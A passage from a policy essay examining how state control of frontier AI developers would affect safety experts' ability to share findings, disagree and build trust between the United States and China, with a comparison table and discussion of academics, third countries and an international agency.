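The table below applies the five conditions that matter more than an expert's employer to three ways of organizing state control. Its first column is partly a forecast, because no country is publicly known to have a state project of this kind.

| Condition | Civil servants in a state project | Staff of private firms under classified contracts | Staff of government institutes beside private firms |
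|---|---|---|---|
| Access to decision makers | Good, because they work for the officials in charge | Mixed, because managers usually speak for the company | Good at home, but they advise and cannot require |
| Contact with foreign colleagues | Poor if the project is secret, because each meeting needs approval | Mixed, because export rules can stop it overnight | Good with allies, limited with rivals |
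| Freedom to share findings | Poor, unless the state runs the project as open research | Mixed, because both the company and the state can refuse | Good for most test results, with some details withheld |
| Freedom to disagree | Poor, because critics may have no other employer in the field | Fair, because the company can object and staff can move to a rival | Fair on evidence, limited on policy |
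| Credibility with the other side | Poor for claims that a rival cannot check | Poor, because rivals see the company as part of the security state | Fair, because they criticize their own country's companies |

Experts in a state project would mainly gain access. They would probably know before anyone else what the newest models could do, and could tell the officials who decide whether to continue development. But if the state took over every frontier developer, a researcher who resigned in protest could not move to a competitor, as safety researchers often can today, and would lose access to the most capable models.

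Private-sector staff working on classified contracts may still have a powerful employer to defend them. Anthropic criticized the June order within hours, which few civil servants could have done. But that was the company's position, and we do not know whether its safety researchers agreed. Contracts can also damage trust abroad. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already treat the engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that Washington will not let private safety commitments constrain it. A warning from Anthropic's researchers may therefore sound in Beijing like a warning from the American government.

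Institutes that work alongside private firms do best overall, but they can lose their advantages. Companies can stop giving them early access where no law requires it, and security agencies can ask them to keep results secret. The June 2026 order in the United States uses classification to protect its tests. If American testers cannot describe their methods to foreign colleagues, they will be in much the same position as staff in a state project, even though the companies are still private.

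### Would nationalization end the experts' role?

The argument that state control would make it harder for AI safety experts to help states cooperate is strongest when the government sees its project as part of a race. Any safety researcher on the project could reveal secrets, so officials would have a reason to restrict travel, publication and the hiring of foreigners. The June order shows how quickly the American government can act on this fear. Rival governments would also have reason to distrust these researchers. If American state scientists said that a new model was too dangerous to build, Beijing might suspect that they wanted China to stop while their own project continued.

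Private employment already limits what AI safety researchers can say. Companies hold most of the evidence about their models and have commercial reasons to play down the dangers. A public laboratory would not need to please investors, though it might have to please military leaders. State control should therefore be compared with AI companies as they are, not with a university where anyone can publish anything.

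Second, a state that owns its data centers can open them to inspection without compelling a private company. The US and Soviet governments both backed the official measurements of nuclear tests in 1988, whereas the monitoring project of 1986 was private. State experts might have less freedom to propose an agreement on AI but be more useful in carrying one out.

The third reply is that scientists who work for states have cooperated across borders before. American and Russian weapons engineers did so for two decades, though they held far more dangerous secrets, and many Chinese AI experts already work for public institutions. But the weapons engineers could meet only while both governments wanted them to. They also worked on narrow problems, such as protecting nuclear material, where helping the other side did not give it new weapons.

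The arguments on each side mostly concern different kinds of work. State employees could still check declared facts, agree on definitions and report incidents, because these tasks reveal little and both states can verify much of the result. Persuading a rival state that a future system is dangerous would be much harder, since the evidence would be secret and the rival could not check it. Such persuasion is closer to what Haas meant by an epistemic community's influence. Under a secret state project, AI safety experts would probably still do technical work on agreements that leaders had already decided to make, but would lose much of their ability to change what leaders want.

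A government could avoid part of this loss by keeping its testers separate from the people who build the models. The testers would need the right to publish at least their methods and general results, and to meet foreign colleagues on agreed subjects. Such rules are easier to write before a crisis, because a government that nationalized a developer in response to one would probably be unwilling to adopt them.

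### What outsiders could continue

Academics would be the natural people to keep up contacts if government researchers could not. They can study verification methods, propose common definitions and test any model whose developer lets people download it. Chinese companies publish many such models, so American and Chinese academics can examine the same system without asking either government for access. But the most capable models are usually closed, so academics would have to guess how far their results apply to those models, and their guesses would be less reliable if a state developed the models in secret.

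Experts in third countries have an advantage in dealing with both sides because neither Washington nor Beijing employs them. Singapore has hosted talks on research priorities and built testing software that other countries use. But third countries still depend on the leading developers for access to the newest models, as Britain learned from the June order. They can therefore offer a place to meet and a trusted method more easily than evidence about those models.

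Panels whose members serve in an individual capacity could also continue, and the UN panel already has members from rival countries. But a government employee may formally be an independent member and still need permission to discuss what she knows. If more of the best-informed researchers joined secret projects, the panel would have to rely on people who had not seen the most important evidence, which might make it more independent but less well informed.

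AI safety experts could also work for an international body. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested one like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and thought it could include China. Its staff would have an official right to examine evidence without working for the United States or China. Governments would still decide what the staff could inspect, and the United States, which opposes global rules that could hold AI back, seems unlikely to grant them much access soon.

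### Automated research and the need for experts

Human experts have some protection when a government depends on them. The Cairo Review argues that China is reluctant to nationalize AI companies partly because their best researchers might leave. The same concern could restrain the United States. If AI systems did most of the research, a government would lose less when researchers resigned and could take their objections less seriously. This may happen soon. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help.

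Automation would probably reduce a state's need for people to build AI systems more quickly than its need for people to judge them. Somebody has to decide whether an automated safety test measured the right thing, and the British institute's December results suggest that this is becoming harder. If a model can solve difficult problems without showing its reasoning, officials have less evidence for checking its safety assessment of another model.

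Agreements between rivals are also difficult because China would have little reason to accept a safety report from an American AI system that only Americans had tested, and vice versa. Automation could help if both governments ran the same open test on their own computers and compared the results. Experts from both sides would first have to agree on the test and check that nobody had tampered with it. This might take only a few dozen people, but they would need to understand the systems and be free to talk to one another.
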